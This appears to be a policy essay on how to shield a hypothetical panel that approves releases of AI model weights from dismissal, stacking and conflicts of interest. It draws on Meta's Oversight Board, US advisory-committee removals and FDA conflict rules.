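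That September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to let her return to work while her case continued. The majority was troubled that the president had interfered with an official whose duties include advising Congress. The government argued that the Copyright Office exercises executive power even though it is part of the Library of Congress. A 2012 decision by the same court gave that argument some support, because it treated the library as an executive department. In January 2026 the Supreme Court deferred the government's request to remove her until it had decided *Slaughter* and *Cook*. *Slaughter* did not settle which branch the library belongs to. A release panel would have a stronger legal case for protection from the president if congressional leaders appointed its members directly and it had no regulatory duties.

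A state could give its panel both a veto and for-cause protection, because Article II limits only the federal government. The governor's power to remove officials depends on the state's own constitution. The main legal risk comes from the federal government. Congress can override state law, and in December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Developers could also argue that one state was regulating national trade. In 2023 the Supreme Court rejected a similar argument against California's ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, but a state can block pork sales in shops more easily than it can block downloads of an AI model. A veto would be most effective in a state where the developer has its offices and staff, though the developer could move.

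The president has no power to remove members of a truly private panel. Congress called the accounting board in *Free Enterprise Fund* a private nonprofit corporation, but everyone in the case treated it as part of the government because the government had created it and appointed its members. If Congress gave a truly private panel a binding veto, it would face a different rule, which limits the delegation of government power to private parties. The Court applied that rule in *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), where coal producers had the power to set wages and hours for their competitors. In 2025 the Court allowed a private company to help run a telephone subsidy program because a federal commission kept the final say. A private release panel could probably advise an agency in the same way, but the president would control the agency that made the final decision.

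The remaining option is for a developer to promise by contract to follow a private panel's decisions. The president could not dismiss the panel's members, and courts would not have to decide whether they are officers of the United States. But the strength of the promise would depend on the contract's terms and on who can enforce them. The government could also still press the developer in other ways, such as through export controls, and the developer may be able to choose, pay or replace the people who are supposed to restrain it.

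## How trustees appoint and remove members of Meta's Oversight Board

Meta has made a promise of this kind to its Oversight Board, a private body that reviews the company's decisions about what people may post on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. Users who lose an appeal inside Meta can take the case to the Board, and Meta has agreed to carry out the Board's decision on that post unless doing so could break the law. Judging a post is a much smaller task than judging an AI model, but the Board's founders faced the same difficulty as anyone designing a private release panel, which is that the company under review was also paying for the reviewers.

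### The trust and the company

Oversight Board LLC, not Meta, signs a contract with each Board member, pays the members and employs the staff. The company is owned by a trust that Meta, then called Facebook, funded in October 2019. In a trust, trustees hold money and must spend it on a stated purpose. Delaware allows trusts that serve a purpose instead of a named beneficiary, and Business Law Today (2019) notes that the founder can divide the trustees' duties among them.

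The corporate trustee, a trust company linked to the bank Brown Brothers Harriman, holds the money and keeps the accounts. Each individual trustee also serves as an "individual manager" of the Oversight Board's company. The Board's *How We Are Governed* listed six of them in April 2025, including a former judge of South Africa's Constitutional Court and a former dean of Yale Law School. The chair, Stephen Neal, is a lawyer who also sat on the board of Nvidia. Individual trustees earn $200,000 a year and the chair earns $220,000, both adjusted for inflation since 2019.

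### From vacancy to renewal

Under the Oversight Board's bylaws of June 2025, a membership committee of at least three sitting members searches for new members. One of the Board's three to five co-chairs leads the committee. It collects suggestions through a public website, interviews candidates (sometimes with help from a search firm), and presents a slate to the Board. The Board's charter (2023) also allows Meta to propose candidates.

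The Board votes on each candidate separately, and a majority of the members present can select a candidate. If the Board had 21 members, 11 would make a quorum, and six of those 11 could select a new member.

The individual managers then have 30 days to appoint or reject the candidate. They must keep a balance among seven world regions, but the bylaws list no other grounds for rejection and don't require an explanation. The managers can't appoint someone the Board hasn't approved, so the Board co-opts its own members, subject to the managers' confirmation.

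A new member serves for three years and may serve up to nine in total. Twice a year, the membership committee sends the managers a list of eligible members who want another term. The managers automatically approve those who have fulfilled their contracts. Automatic approval removes much of the usual objection to renewable terms, because members who do their share of the work shouldn't need anyone's favor to stay.

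The managers still decide whether a member has fulfilled her duties, and some of those duties are hard to measure. For example, the charter expects members to protect the Board's "professional reputation" and to foster collegiality. A manager who disliked a member's decisions could find fault with her on either count.

Anonymity also gives members some protection. A panel of five normally decides each case, and the Board publishes any dissenting views but not the panelists' names.

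### Two ways to remove a member

The charter allows the trustees to remove a member before her term ends only for breaking the code of conduct, and never for her content decisions. People who commented on an early draft had worried that the company would hold the removal power. In its report on that consultation, Facebook (2019) confirmed that the trust would hold it.

The Board can start the removal of a member if two-thirds of its members, not counting the accused, vote for it. On a 21-member Board, that means 14 of the other 20. The individual managers must then approve the removal. They can also remove a member without a Board vote, either on their own initiative or after a complaint from the Board, its executive director or the public.

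Both routes require the consent of the individual trustees, who are the same people as the individual managers. When there are six of them, four can decide to remove a member and then consent to their own decision. The requirement makes them act in a second legal role, as trustees with a duty to the trust's purpose, but it doesn't bring anyone new into the decision.

Much then depends on the code of conduct, which has precise rules on gifts, confidential information and working for Meta. But its list of disqualifications also includes anything that "creates a reputational risk to the board or its mission", which could describe a member who angered an important politician. The code also treats partisan public criticism of an elected official as a conflict of interest.

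The bylaws don't guarantee an accused member a hearing, an outside fact-finder or an appeal, though her contract might. The trustees choose the penalty. The company keeps its discussions of reported violations confidential, so outsiders might never learn that a charge was a pretext.

The company's own rules are looser than the charter. Under the Oversight Board's company agreement (2023), the managers may end a member's contract if she has not met her responsibilities under the contract, the charter, the bylaws or the agreement itself. That covers more than breaches of the code. The bylaws rank the agreement above the charter if the two conflict. Since the agreement also tells the managers to be guided by the charter, the ban on removal for content decisions should survive, but a lawyer for the trustees would have something to argue with. (The 2025 bylaws mention a class of managers who don't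 appear in the 2023 agreement, so the trustees have probably amended it since.)

Co-chairs have less protection in that role than they do as Board members. The managers can remove them from the post without stating a reason, although they remain on the Board. Co-chairs lead the committees that select cases and candidates, so whoever controls these posts has some influence over what the Board discusses and who joins it.

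### Meta's part in the first appointments

Because the Board had no existing members to choose the first ones, Meta chose the co-chairs, and then Meta and the co-chairs together selected the other members. Facebook's *Establishing Structure and Governance for an Independent Oversight Board* (2019) described this arrangement as temporary and said the Board would lead later selections.

The trustees formally appointed these members, but the rules for the start-up period allowed very little scrutiny. At first, the corporate trustee was also the only individual trustee. While it held both roles, it had to approve Meta's choice unless the appointment would violate sanctions, money-laundering or bribery laws.

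Meta's early influence fades slowly because a member who joined in 2020 can stay until 2029, and the founding members could vote on the people who joined after them. A developer that set up a release panel this way could give it a lasting majority of people who favored publishing open weights, though the rules contain no evidence that Meta chose badly or picked allies. An academy or a group of universities could choose the founding co-chairs instead.

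### What Meta still controls

Meta cannot revoke the trust. Under the trust agreement in the Oversight Board's *Deed of Amendment* (2023), the company may swap the trust's assets only for others of equal value. If the individual trustees decide that the trust can no longer fulfil its purpose, Meta and the trustees choose organisations that protect free expression to receive the remaining money.

Meta appoints every individual trustee and names the chair. A trustee's first term is two years, followed by three-year terms without limit on their number. Around the end of each term, Meta has six months in which it can direct the trustee to resign, "with or without cause". If Meta does nothing, a new term begins.

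The Board's members have better protection than the trustees who supervise them. A member who does her work can expect automatic renewal, while a trustee depends on Meta to renew the $200,000 post every three years.

During a term, Meta can remove a trustee only for cause. Under the agreement, cause includes a formal complaint that anyone has filed with law enforcement, in any country, accusing the trustee of gross negligence, willful misconduct, reckless indifference or a crime of moral turpitude, even if nobody has investigated it. The corporate trustee can also remove an individual trustee without cause if the other individual trustees agree.

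If six trustees had three-year terms ending at even intervals, one window would always be open, and Meta could replace four of the six in 12 to 18 months. It might be able to move faster, because the bylaws allow no more than six individual trustees but the trust agreement, which prevails in a conflict, allows 11. Meta could try to appoint five more at once, direct one of the original six to resign, and fill that place too, which would give its new appointees six of 11 votes.

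This drastic step would probably destroy the Board's reputation. The six trustees who signed the 2023 amendment were the same six listed in April 2025, which suggests that Meta kept them in place during that period. Even a majority of trustees friendly to Meta could not lawfully tell the Board how to decide a case. To influence its decisions, they would have to reject candidates as seats opened or accuse sitting members of breaking the code of conduct.

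### Who pays for the Board

Meta's funding of the trust gives it a simpler form of influence. The company committed $130 million in December 2019 and another $150 million in July 2022. The bylaws describe Meta's grant as irrevocable and require the company to fund the trust in advance for at least six years. Facebook's *An Update on Building a Global Oversight Board* (2019) made the trust responsible for reviewing the budget and running the payroll, so Meta doesn't pay members directly.

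Until the money it has paid in advance runs out, Meta can't stop a member's salary after a decision it dislikes. The charter also forbids the trust to make pay depend on how cases come out. But the corporate trustee can only recommend further funding. Meta decides in its "sole and absolute discretion" whether to provide it, based on reports about the Board's effectiveness.

The trust reached its sixth anniversary in October 2025. The Board was still working a year later, but its rules don't oblige Meta to fund it indefinitely. In 2024 the trust cut some of the Board's staff. Such cuts remove no members but can leave them with fewer people to check what the company tells them. This would be a serious weakness for a release panel, which would need engineers and expensive computing time to run tests.

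### Who can change the rules

Meta must also consent to several kinds of amendment.

| Rules | Who must agree to a change |
|---|---|
| Charter, including the ban on removal for content decisions | A majority of the individual trustees, a majority of the Board, and Meta |
| Trust agreement | The individual trustees, the corporate trustee and Meta |
| Company agreement | The individual trustees and the corporate trustee; Meta only for a clause on planning meetings |
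| Bylaws on choosing and renewing members | Two-thirds of the Board and the individual managers |
| Bylaws on the managers' power to remove members | The individual managers, the corporate trustee and Meta |
| Code of conduct | The individual managers; also Meta for rules on conflicts of interest, government contacts and disqualification |

Meta can't delete the charter's protection for members without the Board's agreement, but it can block changes that would strengthen that protection or let someone else choose the trustees. It must not unreasonably withhold consent to changes to the bylaws.

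The trustees have more freedom with the company agreement. They can widen the grounds for ending a member's contract without asking the Board, even though the agreement takes precedence over the charter that the Board helps to protect. A release panel's founders should put the removal rules in whichever document takes precedence and require the panel's consent to change them.

### The Board's record of criticizing Meta

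In 2021, as the Board considered whether Facebook had been right to ban Donald Trump, critics thought the company had set it up to avoid responsibility for politically sensitive decisions, according to The Independent. Suzanne Nossel, who then led the free-expression group PEN America and later joined the Board, thought Facebook would not have created it unless doing so was good for business. But she saw the trust and its separate trustees as efforts to make the Board "genuinely independent". Fortune (2021) described the members as outsiders but said the structure made their independence less clear.

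Critics plausibly argue that Meta wants someone else to take the blame for hard decisions, but this motive doesn't show whether the members are independent. A company with that motive has a reason to choose credible people and leave them alone, at least while their decisions do it little harm.

Members have continued to criticize Meta. On September 10, 2026, the Oversight Board's co-chairs responded to Meta's plan to test community notes, corrections written by users, in 16 Latin American countries. They asked for data from the United States before any expansion and said Meta had not yet sent a report they requested on how it would judge the risks in each country. They also urged Meta not to treat the notes as a replacement for fact-checking.

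Later that month, MediaPost's *Oversight Board* (2026) reported two decisions that faulted Meta's protections against deepfakes. One of them, the Oversight Board's *AI Video Faking UK Politician’s Immigration Views* (2026), overturned Meta's decision to leave up a fake video that contained hate speech against refugees.

On October 20 the Oversight Board's co-chairs criticized Meta for removing an Instagram account belonging to No Kings, an American protest movement, shortly before the midterm elections. They also objected to restrictions on the advertising accounts of Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, who was running for reelection. Combs (2026) reported in *Oversight board blasts Meta for removing content linked to 'No Kings' movement* that Meta blamed technical glitches. The co-chairs added that Meta still had not published measures of how well its election work performs, which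 the Board had called for after Brazil's 2022 election.

The co-chairs would probably have criticized Meta more politely if they had feared losing their posts. But a critical statement only causes Meta some embarrassment, and complying with an order about one video costs it almost nothing. A panel that blocked the release of a developer's newest model could cost the developer billions. The Board's record can't show whether Meta would tolerate such a decision.

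The unanswered request from Brazil also points to the limits of the Board's authority. Its decisions on individual posts are binding, but its policy recommendations are not. In January 2025 Meta announced that it would replace its US fact-checking programme with community notes and loosen some of its rules on speech. It could do this without removing any Board members or disobeying a binding decision. The Board judges posts against Meta's own policies and values, so Meta changes the rules the Board applies when it changes its policies.

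A developer could do the same to a release panel. If the company wrote the safety standard, it could raise the permitted level of risk the week before applying for approval. The panel's nine reviewers would then have to approve a model they would have refused under the old standard, even if their positions were completely secure.

### Nine release reviewers under these rules

If the nine-member panel worked under the Board's rules and its undecided member voted against publishing open weights, the developer could not immediately dismiss her. It would first have to change the trustees, who would then have to find or invent a breach of the code. The US president could not dismiss her either. She would be considerably better protected than a panel member who serves at will.

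The developer's promise to obey the panel is the weaker point. The charter makes the Board's decisions binding, but in the trust agreement Meta says only that it and its platforms "intend to follow" them. If a developer ignored its panel and published the weights, the company that held the members' contracts might be able to sue under its own contract with the developer. But the developer would have appointed the managers who decide whether that company sues. It would be safer to give an outside body, such as a university or a state attorney general, a contractual right to seek a court order before publication.

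A release panel would also need to act earlier than the Board does. Meta usually acts first and the Board reviews the decision afterward, aiming to finish within 90 days of announcing the case. That order wouldn't work for open weights, so the panel's contract would have to forbid publication until the members had voted. The contract would also have to guarantee access to test results, because Meta can refuse the Board's requests for information it considers unnecessary or too sensitive to share.

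Several developers could share one trust, so that no single developer supplied all the money. Since August 2023, the Oversight Board's trust has been able to support review bodies for other online platforms. But another company that paid into it would have no say over the trustees, because the trust agreement reserves that power for Meta. A shared trust for AI would work better if the developers paid fixed fees and outside institutions appointed the trustees. Its role would still be narrower than that of Anthropic's trust, which helps choose the company's directors.

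None of these protections would shield the panel from governments. Meta can withhold a case from the Board if the content is illegal in a relevant jurisdiction and a decision to allow it could lead to "adverse governmental action" against the company. Meta makes that assessment itself. If a release panel had a similar exception, an official could keep a case from it by threatening the developer. The code forbids members to discuss their cases with government officials, but the official wouldn't need to speak to a member.

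A government can also use sanctions against individual members and trustees. Under the code, a member meets a condition for disqualification if a government sanctions her over export controls, corruption, money laundering or similar matters, and the trustees review such cases. The rule is stricter for trustees, because neither Meta nor the other trustees can waive a disqualification based on government sanctions. A government willing to misuse its sanctions powers could therefore force out trustees, who are supposed to protect the panel, and Meta would choose their replacements.

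## Replacing a panel without proving cause

An official who wants a different panel seldom needs sanctions. Proving that each of nine members did something wrong is slow and invites lawsuits, so governments have often changed expert bodies without accusing any individual. They have dismissed all the members, changed the rules on who may serve, left seats empty, or replaced the institution itself.

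### Dismissing everyone at once

Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. dismissed all 17 members of the vaccine advisory committee in June 2025. They had fixed, overlapping terms, but no statute limited the grounds for removing them. Kennedy accused the committee as a whole of conflicts of interest and didn't have to prove anything about individual members. His department said more frankly that the Biden administration had appointed all 17, and that without the dismissals the new administration could not have filled a majority of the seats until 2028. Staggered terms are meant to cause that kind of delay, but Kennedy avoided it by dismissing everyone in one day.

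The replacement members soon changed the government's advice. The order that later suspended their appointments, Murphy's *Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs’ Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), describes three votes. In June 2025 the new members recommended that manufacturers stop using thimerosal, a preservative, in flu vaccines. In September they stopped recommending routine COVID vaccination and left the decision to patients and their doctors. In December they voted eight to three to let parents decide whether a newborn gets the hepatitis B vaccine, if the mother has tested negative for the virus. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) adopted all three changes.

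The doctors' groups that sued won most of what they asked for in March 2026, but they did not get the old committee back. Both sides' proposed remedies troubled Judge Murphy. The groups wanted him to bar the committee from meeting. The government wanted him to suspend only enough appointees to restore balance, which would have meant a judge picking the members. As a compromise, he suspended the challenged appointments and the votes, and left the department to assemble a lawful committee. In *Defendants-Appellants' Motion to Calendar Oral Argument at the Earliest Available Date*, the government's lawyers, Woodward, Mimnaugh and Zorn (2026), stressed that the appeal was not about reseating the dismissed members.

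The March order was still the latest ruling when the appeals court in Boston heard the case on October 6. According to Raymond, the government had appealed only the part about the appointments, so the suspension of the votes was no longer in dispute there. IDSA Reporter's *ACIP disruption leaves vaccine policy questions unresolved* (2026) said in November that the department was accepting nominations for new members until the end of December. The lawsuit had undone the new committee's votes, which is much more than most removal cases achieve, but the 17 people who had been removed had not regained their seats.

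A for-cause clause would have been the most direct protection, and it might survive *Trump v. Slaughter* if the panel only advises. Congress could also limit how fast seats are filled. Suppose an appointing authority could fill no more than three of a release panel's nine seats in any 12 months, and the panel needed six members to act. A president who dismissed all nine could appoint three people at once and three more a year later, so he would have no working panel for a year. The same limit would slow an honest rebuilding after a plane crash or a bribery scandal, so the law would need an exception for such cases.

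A Democratic administration cleared out scientific committees before Kennedy did. In March 2021 Michael Regan, President Biden's head of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), dismissed every member of two panels of outside scientists, more than 40 people in all. The panels were the agency's general Science Advisory Board and the seven-member Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee, which advises on limits for pollutants such as soot and ozone. Regan said he was repairing the damage that the previous administration had done to the selection of advisers, and he invited the people he dismissed to apply again. He named a new clean-air committee after about three months and a new board after about four.

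In January 2025, eight days after Trump's second inauguration, the EPA's acting head dismissed the members of both panels again.

Regan's reasons look better than his successors' because of the 2017 eligibility rule described below, and he ran an open search before choosing anyone. His care probably also helped in court, where a dismissed adviser complained that the new clean-air committee had no scientists from industry. In February 2022 a federal judge refused to stop the committee's work. But Regan used the same power as his successors, which made their use of it harder to criticize. A scientist who joins either panel now has to assume that her seat lasts only until the White House changes parties, whatever term her appointment letter gives.

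If mass dismissals had been banned in 2021, Regan would have had to work for years with committees that his predecessors had selected under a rule that courts had since found unlawful. A release panel's statute could address this problem narrowly by ending the terms of members whose own appointments a court has found unlawful and protecting everyone else.

### Changing who may serve

Scott Pruitt, Trump's first EPA administrator, announced the unlawful rule in October 2017. It barred anyone who held one of the agency's research grants from sitting on its advisory committees. Pruitt argued that scientists who took the agency's money were not independent of it, and pointed out that members of three committees had received about $77 million in grants over three years. This is a fair worry in principle, but the rule exempted grants to state, local and tribal governments and did not restrict scientists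 funded by the industries that the EPA regulates. University researchers, who depend on grants, had to give up either the grant or the seat.

Three courts ruled against the EPA in 2020. In February a federal judge in New York found that the agency had not explained why it no longer thought ordinary ethics rules were enough to deal with grants. In March the appeals court in Boston revived a separate lawsuit, *Union of Concerned Scientists v. Wheeler*, and held that judges can enforce the fair-balance requirement for advisory committees. In April the appeals court in Washington also found the agency's explanation inadequate. The EPA decided not to appeal the New York ruling and gave up the rule. By then the rule had shaped more than two years of appointments, and none of the court decisions reinstated the scientists who had left.

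The agency lost mainly because it had explained the rule badly, so a similar rule with a careful justification might survive. Pruitt had also made the rule easy to challenge by putting it in writing. In the vaccine case, the government and the states supporting the doctors agree that the EPA had issued a written directive and that Kennedy had not, but they disagree about what follows from this. Woodward and colleagues argue that where there is no directive, courts should review the committee's balance only after its advice has produced a final decision. If the appeals court accepts this, an official who quietly replaces people will be harder to sue in time than one who publishes a rule. For open weights, a review after the final decision could come too late.

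Kennedy has since also used his authority as health secretary to rewrite the committee's charter, which sets out its duties and the expertise its members need. CIDRAP's *New ACIP charter could allow RFK Jr. to further restrict vaccine access* reports that the new version redefines members' qualifications and shifts the committee's attention beyond vaccines. A department spokeswoman said the changes clarified the committee's role and preserved its mission. A lawyer for the pediatricians called them an attempt to "make things look better on paper".

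The charter matters because Murphy relied on the old one. It required expertise in areas such as vaccine research, clinical use or safety, and he compared each new member's career with that list. He found, for example, that a professor of operations management who had published two papers on vaccines, both within months of his appointment, probably did not qualify. A judge who reviews the next set of appointments may have a looser list. The general regulation on advisory committees has become looser too. Until December 2025 it required agencies to write a plan for balanced membership when they set up or renewed a committee, and Murphy also cited the vaccine committee's plan as evidence against the new appointments.

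A release panel would be an easy target for this method, since almost any rule about AI expertise, however sensible it sounds, shuts out one side or the other. Requiring members to have trained a frontier model would fill the panel with current and former employees of a few developers. Banning anyone who has taken money from a charity concerned with AI risk could remove many of the people who would vote no. Congress could protect the panel by writing the qualifications into the statute and applying any later change only to seats that fall vacant in the ordinary way. If a new rule disqualified five of nine members with evenly staggered six-year terms, those five would leave as their terms ended, over a period of up to six years, instead of all leaving on the day the rule was announced.

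### Leaving too few members to act

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board examines whether US counterterrorism programmes, including surveillance, respect people's rights. It has five seats, and three members make a quorum. In January 2025 the White House told the three Democratic members to resign and dismissed them when they refused. One seat was already vacant, so only one member, a Republican, remained. She could keep working with the staff, but the board could no longer vote on a report.

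Two of the dismissed members sued. The board's statute gives members six-year terms and doesn't mention removal. Under an earlier version, they served at the president's pleasure, but Congress removed that wording in 2007. In May 2025 Judge Reggie Walton inferred from the board's design and its job of overseeing the executive that Congress had meant to protect its members, and he ordered that the two be allowed to return. An appeals court suspended his order on July 1 and later sided with the president. Walton's reading of what Congress wanted was reasonable, but protections that depend on inference have had poor prospects since the Supreme Court decided *Braidwood*, a few days before the suspension.

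A president can produce the same result without dismissing anyone. The board also lacked a quorum from January 2017 to October 2018, because members left and nobody replaced them. A court could not have reinstated anyone, since nobody had been wrongly removed.

The effect of emptying a panel depends on what happens when the panel does nothing. Surveillance continues whether or not the privacy board reports on it, so emptying the board leaves the programmes unexamined. The vaccine committee, by contrast, ordinarily has to act before a new vaccine gets the recommendation that requires private insurers to pay for it in full. Woodward and colleagues give the example of a flu vaccine for people aged 50 and over, which regulators approved on August 5, 2026. With no functioning committee, it could not get a recommendation through the ordinary process.

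Suppose eight of a release panel's nine members think a model is too dangerous to publish, but a president who wants it published can dismiss members at will. The panel needs six members for a quorum and decides by a majority of those taking part.

If the developer needs the panel's approval, the president can't secure a release just by dismissing members. Once he has dismissed four, the remaining five lack a quorum, and the weights stay private. If he dismisses all eight opponents, he has one ally and must find five more members before the panel can vote. He might keep a few opponents to reach a quorum, but they could refuse to attend. Without the quorum rule, the one remaining ally could approve the release alone the same day.

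Now suppose the developer may publish after 60 days unless the panel objects. The president again dismisses four of the eight opponents. The other four still want to object and would win the vote by four to one, but five members are too few to hold it, so the developer publishes on the sixty-first day. The quorum rule makes it easier for the president to prevent an objection, because without it he would have had to dismiss seven of the eight opponents, leaving one member on each side.

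On a panel with n seats and a quorum of q, emptying n − q + 1 seats stops the panel from acting. If a president dismisses everyone except one ally, the panel needs q − 1 new members before it can act again.

| Quorum on a nine-seat panel | Empty seats that stop an objection | New members needed for an approval |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 2 |
| 5 | 5 | 4 |
| 6 | 4 | 5 |
| 7 | 3 | 6 |

A panel whose approval is required for a release should therefore have a high quorum, and a panel that must object to prevent a release should have a low one. Letting any two members of an objecting panel pause the deadline until the full panel has voted would be safer still. The president in the example would then have to dismiss seven opponents before the deadline, but two stubborn members could sometimes delay the release of a harmless model.

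A high quorum, like a seven-vote rule, also lets a president *block* a company's release by emptying seats. This would stop every other developer's applications too, including those of companies that support him, which is some deterrent. But developers of harmless models would also have to wait, and the privacy board's experience suggests that the wait could last 21 months.

### Replacing the institution

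Hungary ended a regulator's term by abolishing his office, which meant the government could say it hadn't dismissed anybody. In 2008, parliament elected András Jóri as data protection commissioner for six years. At the start of 2012, under a new constitution, the government replaced the commissioner's office with a new authority under someone else, ending Jóri's term more than two and a half years early.

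The European Commission took the case to the EU Court of Justice because EU law required national data protection authorities to act with "complete independence". Hungary argued that a country may organise its own institutions as it likes. In *Commission v Hungary* (2014), the court agreed, but held that the country must still let the person in office finish the term unless it has an objective reason to end it early that fits the rules on removal. A reorganisation isn't such a reason in itself. If it were, the court reasoned, supervisors would know that a government could end their terms by reorganising their offices, and the threat might lead to "prior compliance" with its wishes.

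This is a good rule, but it was enforceable only because EU law overrode Hungary's own. Even so, the judgment came in April 2014, 27 months after Jóri left and five months before his term would have ended, and his successor kept the post. A release panel's statute could copy the principle by transferring the panel's members, for the rest of their terms, to any other body that takes over its work. In the United States, an ordinary statute can bind the president to this but not a later Congress, which could repeal the transfer clause in the same bill that abolished the panel.

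Bodies without a statute are easier to remove. The US Cyber Safety Review Board, which President Biden created by executive order, brought officials and private experts together to investigate serious hacking incidents. In 2024 it blamed Microsoft for avoidable security failures that had let Chinese hackers read government email. On the first day of Trump's second term, the acting homeland security secretary ended all memberships of the department's advisory committees, including the board. The board was then investigating how other Chinese hackers had broken into American telephone companies. The department had asked Congress in 2023 to put the board into law, but Congress had not done so. A statute might not have protected the members, but it could have obliged the department to keep a board and finish the investigation.

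Some methods don't require removing any members. A president who has four allies on a nine-member panel can get a majority by persuading Congress to add two seats and filling both. Cutting the staff or the computing budget may leave members unable to run the tests. An official can also bypass the panel. According to Murphy, Kennedy did not consult the old committee, which was still in place, before telling the CDC in May 2025 to stop recommending COVID vaccines for healthy children and pregnant women.

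### Rules that keep a panel working

Fixing the number of seats in the statute is the simplest defence against enlargement, and it has almost no drawbacks, because a panel that later needs another kind of expertise can hire advisers.

Holdover service keeps seats occupied after terms expire, but it doesn't protect against dismissal, because an official who can dismiss a member during her term can also dismiss her after it. For panels that only advise, Congress could let dismissed members keep their seats until their successors have gone through the full selection process. The 17 members Kennedy dismissed would then have kept serving during the search for their replacements, which took about two years under the old procedure. This provision would also let a member dismissed for taking a bribe keep her seat, so misconduct would need separate treatment.

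A reserve list names people in advance to fill vacant seats automatically. American criminal courts do something similar with alternate jurors, who sit through the trial and replace jurors who drop out. The alternates step in in a fixed order, so neither side can choose the replacement. On a release panel, a reserve list would defeat the tactic of leaving seats empty, but it can also help a president who wants a release, as the nine-seat example shows.

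Suppose the president dismisses all eight opponents, and eight people from the reserve list replace them the same day. The president already has one ally, so at least four of the eight replacements must favor the release to give the president a majority. If each is equally likely to favor or oppose it, the probability of that is 163/256, or about 64 per cent. The reserve list is an improvement if the panel must object to stop a release, because without the list the release was certain, but it is much worse if the panel must approve a release, because without the list the panel could not have approved anything.

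Three measures could keep the benefit. Replacements could be barred from voting on any application that the dismissed members had begun to consider, unless the panel had lacked a quorum for, say, 120 days. Approval could also require seven votes. The president would then need the votes of six of the eight replacements, and his chance of getting them would fall to about 14 per cent. Finally, each seat could have its own alternate, picked by the same university or professional society at the same time as the member, so that removing a sceptic would probably bring in someone with similar views. If the panel has a legal veto, though, someone with the constitutional power to appoint officers must also appoint the alternates, and the president may be able to dismiss them too.

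The most important choice is what happens when a deadline passes without a decision. Until 2016, for example, US law let a company start making a new chemical 90 days after notifying the EPA unless the agency acted to stop it. Congress then changed the law so that a company must wait until the EPA has ruled on the chemical's risks. If the agency misses its deadline, the company gets its fee back but still can't start. Companies have complained about long delays ever since, with some reason, because many reviews run well past 90 days.

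Open weights need the second kind of default, because a release that happens without a vote is as permanent as one the panel approved. A closed model could have a less strict default. If the panel missed its deadline, the developer could offer the model to a limited number of customers, on condition that it withdrew access if the panel later voted against release. An official who removed the panel's members could then delay a company's full launch but not stop all its business, and he would gain nothing irreversible.

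## Conflicts of interest and later jobs with developers

Protection from dismissal does little to limit a developer's influence over members of a public panel, because a developer can rarely dismiss them, though it can hire them. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, and many of the people who could evaluate these models have worked for one of those companies, own shares in one, or might want to work for one.

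Developers also recruit from grant-makers and government. Carlsmith (2025), in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, described his move from a grant-maker, where he had led research on the risks of AI, to Anthropic, where he would help design the character of its Claude models. Transformer's *Is Fable the wakeup call DC needed?* reported in June 2026 that OpenAI had hired Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration. By October, Anthropic had appointed at least two former Trump officials that year, one of them to its board, according to a Chinese news report, 财联社's *美国AI巨头打响华盛顿关系战* (2026). Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, describes hiring from the intelligence agencies, one of which decides which models the federal review covers. The companies have good reasons to hire people who understand espionage and Washington,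 and none of these moves is evidence of a favor.

### Before service

A conflict screen checks a candidate's past employers, investments and research funding sources. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to run the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests frontier models for the government. Straight Arrow's *Third AI leader out in a year* reported that the administration pushed him out after four days over his ties to Anthropic. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, reported only that the department had thanked Burns and gone in another direction.

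Concern about someone testing his former employer's models is reasonable. But the administration was also in a bitter dispute with Anthropic at the time, and without a written rule, outsiders can't tell whether officials were applying a conflict-of-interest standard or shutting out a company they disliked. A rule barring reviewers from judging a former employer's models for, say, two years after leaving would treat all developers alike. It would also have let Burns work on other developers' models.

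Shares are a more direct problem than loyalty because their value depends on the panel's next decisions. Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic after four months, told Axios that employees' stock vests (becomes theirs to keep) only after six months, so he had nothing to gain from a higher valuation. Someone who had stayed a little longer would have had a financial interest in the company's valuation. Many of the most experienced candidates for a release panel probably own such shares.

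The stock market listings of 2026 make these shares easier to sell. SpaceX, which also develops AI models, raised $75 billion in June (Transformer, *A Fable about the future of power*), and OpenAI filed to go public the same month (thezvi, *AI #172*). Former employees of a private company can usually sell their shares only when the company lets them, but after a listing and any waiting period they can sell at any time. This makes divestment, which means selling a holding that creates a conflict, a realistic condition of appointment. The drawback is that far more people now own shares in developers, including people who have never worked in AI. Federal ethics rules partly address this by exempting small holdings and diversified funds.

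Grants are harder to screen because the money often arrives indirectly. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) describes a White House adviser and his staff with ties to a nonprofit funded by a major investor in Anthropic. Some people called this a conflict of interest, although an investor's donation to a nonprofit is very different from a salary. Drug regulation has a similar gap. Kanter and Mankowitz (2026), in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, point out that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has paid less attention to patient and consumer representatives than to its scientists, though these representatives may be active in groups that drug companies support. A release panel with a civil-society seat would need to check who funds the groups its civil-society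 member belongs to.

### During service

The FDA's advisory committees are the best-studied panels of this sort. Their members vote on questions such as whether the agency should approve a drug, but the agency makes the final decision. Before each meeting, members list any investments, contracts and grants related to the topic, including those of their spouses and dependent children. If FDA staff find a financial conflict, the member steps aside (recusal) or the agency grants a waiver. The agency can grant a waiver if the interest is too small to affect the member's work or if its need for her expertise outweighs the risk from the conflict.

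GAO's *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026), a review by Congress's auditor, examined 17 meetings of the committees that discuss opioids. Between June 2018 and May 2025, the FDA sent members 496 invitations, which led to 15 recusals and one waiver. Over roughly the same period, it granted 24 waivers to members of its cancer-drug committee. The opioid figures suggest that recusal excludes few experts, but they don't count the well-qualified people the agency never considered because of their ties.

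GAO also found that the FDA had not published how it decides whether a member has a financial conflict, more than 13 years after Congress told it to issue guidance. This would be a serious fault on a release panel, because whoever rules on conflicts can keep a member out of a particular vote without dismissing her, and unpublished criteria make it hard for her to object.

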